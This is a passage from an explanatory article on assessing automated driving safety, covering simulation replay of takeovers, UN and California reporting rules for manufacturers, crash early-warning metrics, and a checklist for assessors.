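Replaying the scene can help separate real alarms from false ones. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that sends the scene to a traffic simulator at the moment a person takes over. The automated driver continues in the simulation, so testers can see whether it would have coped. The simulated traffic may not behave as the real traffic would have, so a successful replay is good evidence of a false alarm only if the automated driver also copes when the scene is changed slightly.

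### What manufacturers must report

Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the 2026 UN rules depend heavily on in-service monitoring and reporting by manufacturers, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, normally a safe stop, when the situation requires it. SAE's April 2026 proposal on this item, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that the text doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, so stopping in one doesn't have to be reported under this item. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend would count as a success. Conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop don't have to be reported under this item either. An assessor should ask for both kinds of case anyway, because the Cruise taxi also eventually stopped.

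Manufacturers must also report performance issues that create an unreasonable risk. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs describes these issues as deviations, degradations or limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its operating conditions. That wording seems broad enough to cover errors that occur when no part is broken, such as repeatedly misreading lorries.

Waiting for crashes is a slow way to find such errors. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested early warning measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. A fleet's records could be searched for cases where the distance to the vehicle ahead shrank dangerously without a takeover request. Most flagged cases would be harmless because crashes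 are rare.

Companies testing in California used to report every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they now report only when the test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The department says the old reports gave little insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary interventions. The new reports should be easier to interpret, but they leave out false alarms, and the company has to decide whether each takeover was necessary. An assessor should therefore see a sample of the takeovers that the company chose not to report.

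### A checklist for an assessor

1. Pick several failures, including one perception error with no broken part, and trace each from the analysis to its monitor, its warning and its safe response.
2. Add up detection, alerting, takeover and stabilising time for each, and compare the total with the time until harm.
3. Inject faults that the developers have not seen, mixed with fault-free trials, and count both misses and false alarms.
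4. Calculate the miss rate that the number of independent trials can rule out, and reject any stronger claim that rests on trials alone.
5. For rarer failures, ask for the evidence that redundant channels share no power supply, software or other cause of failure.
6. Repeat the track tests with a driver who never responds, and check where the car stops as well as whether it stops.
7. Test the handover on people who have not practised it, and judge their driving afterwards as well as their takeover time.
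8. Read the recorder after a staged failure, and check that the request, its cause, the response and the software version are all there.
9. Compare service failures with the original list, and review a sample of takeovers and stops that the manufacturer did not report.
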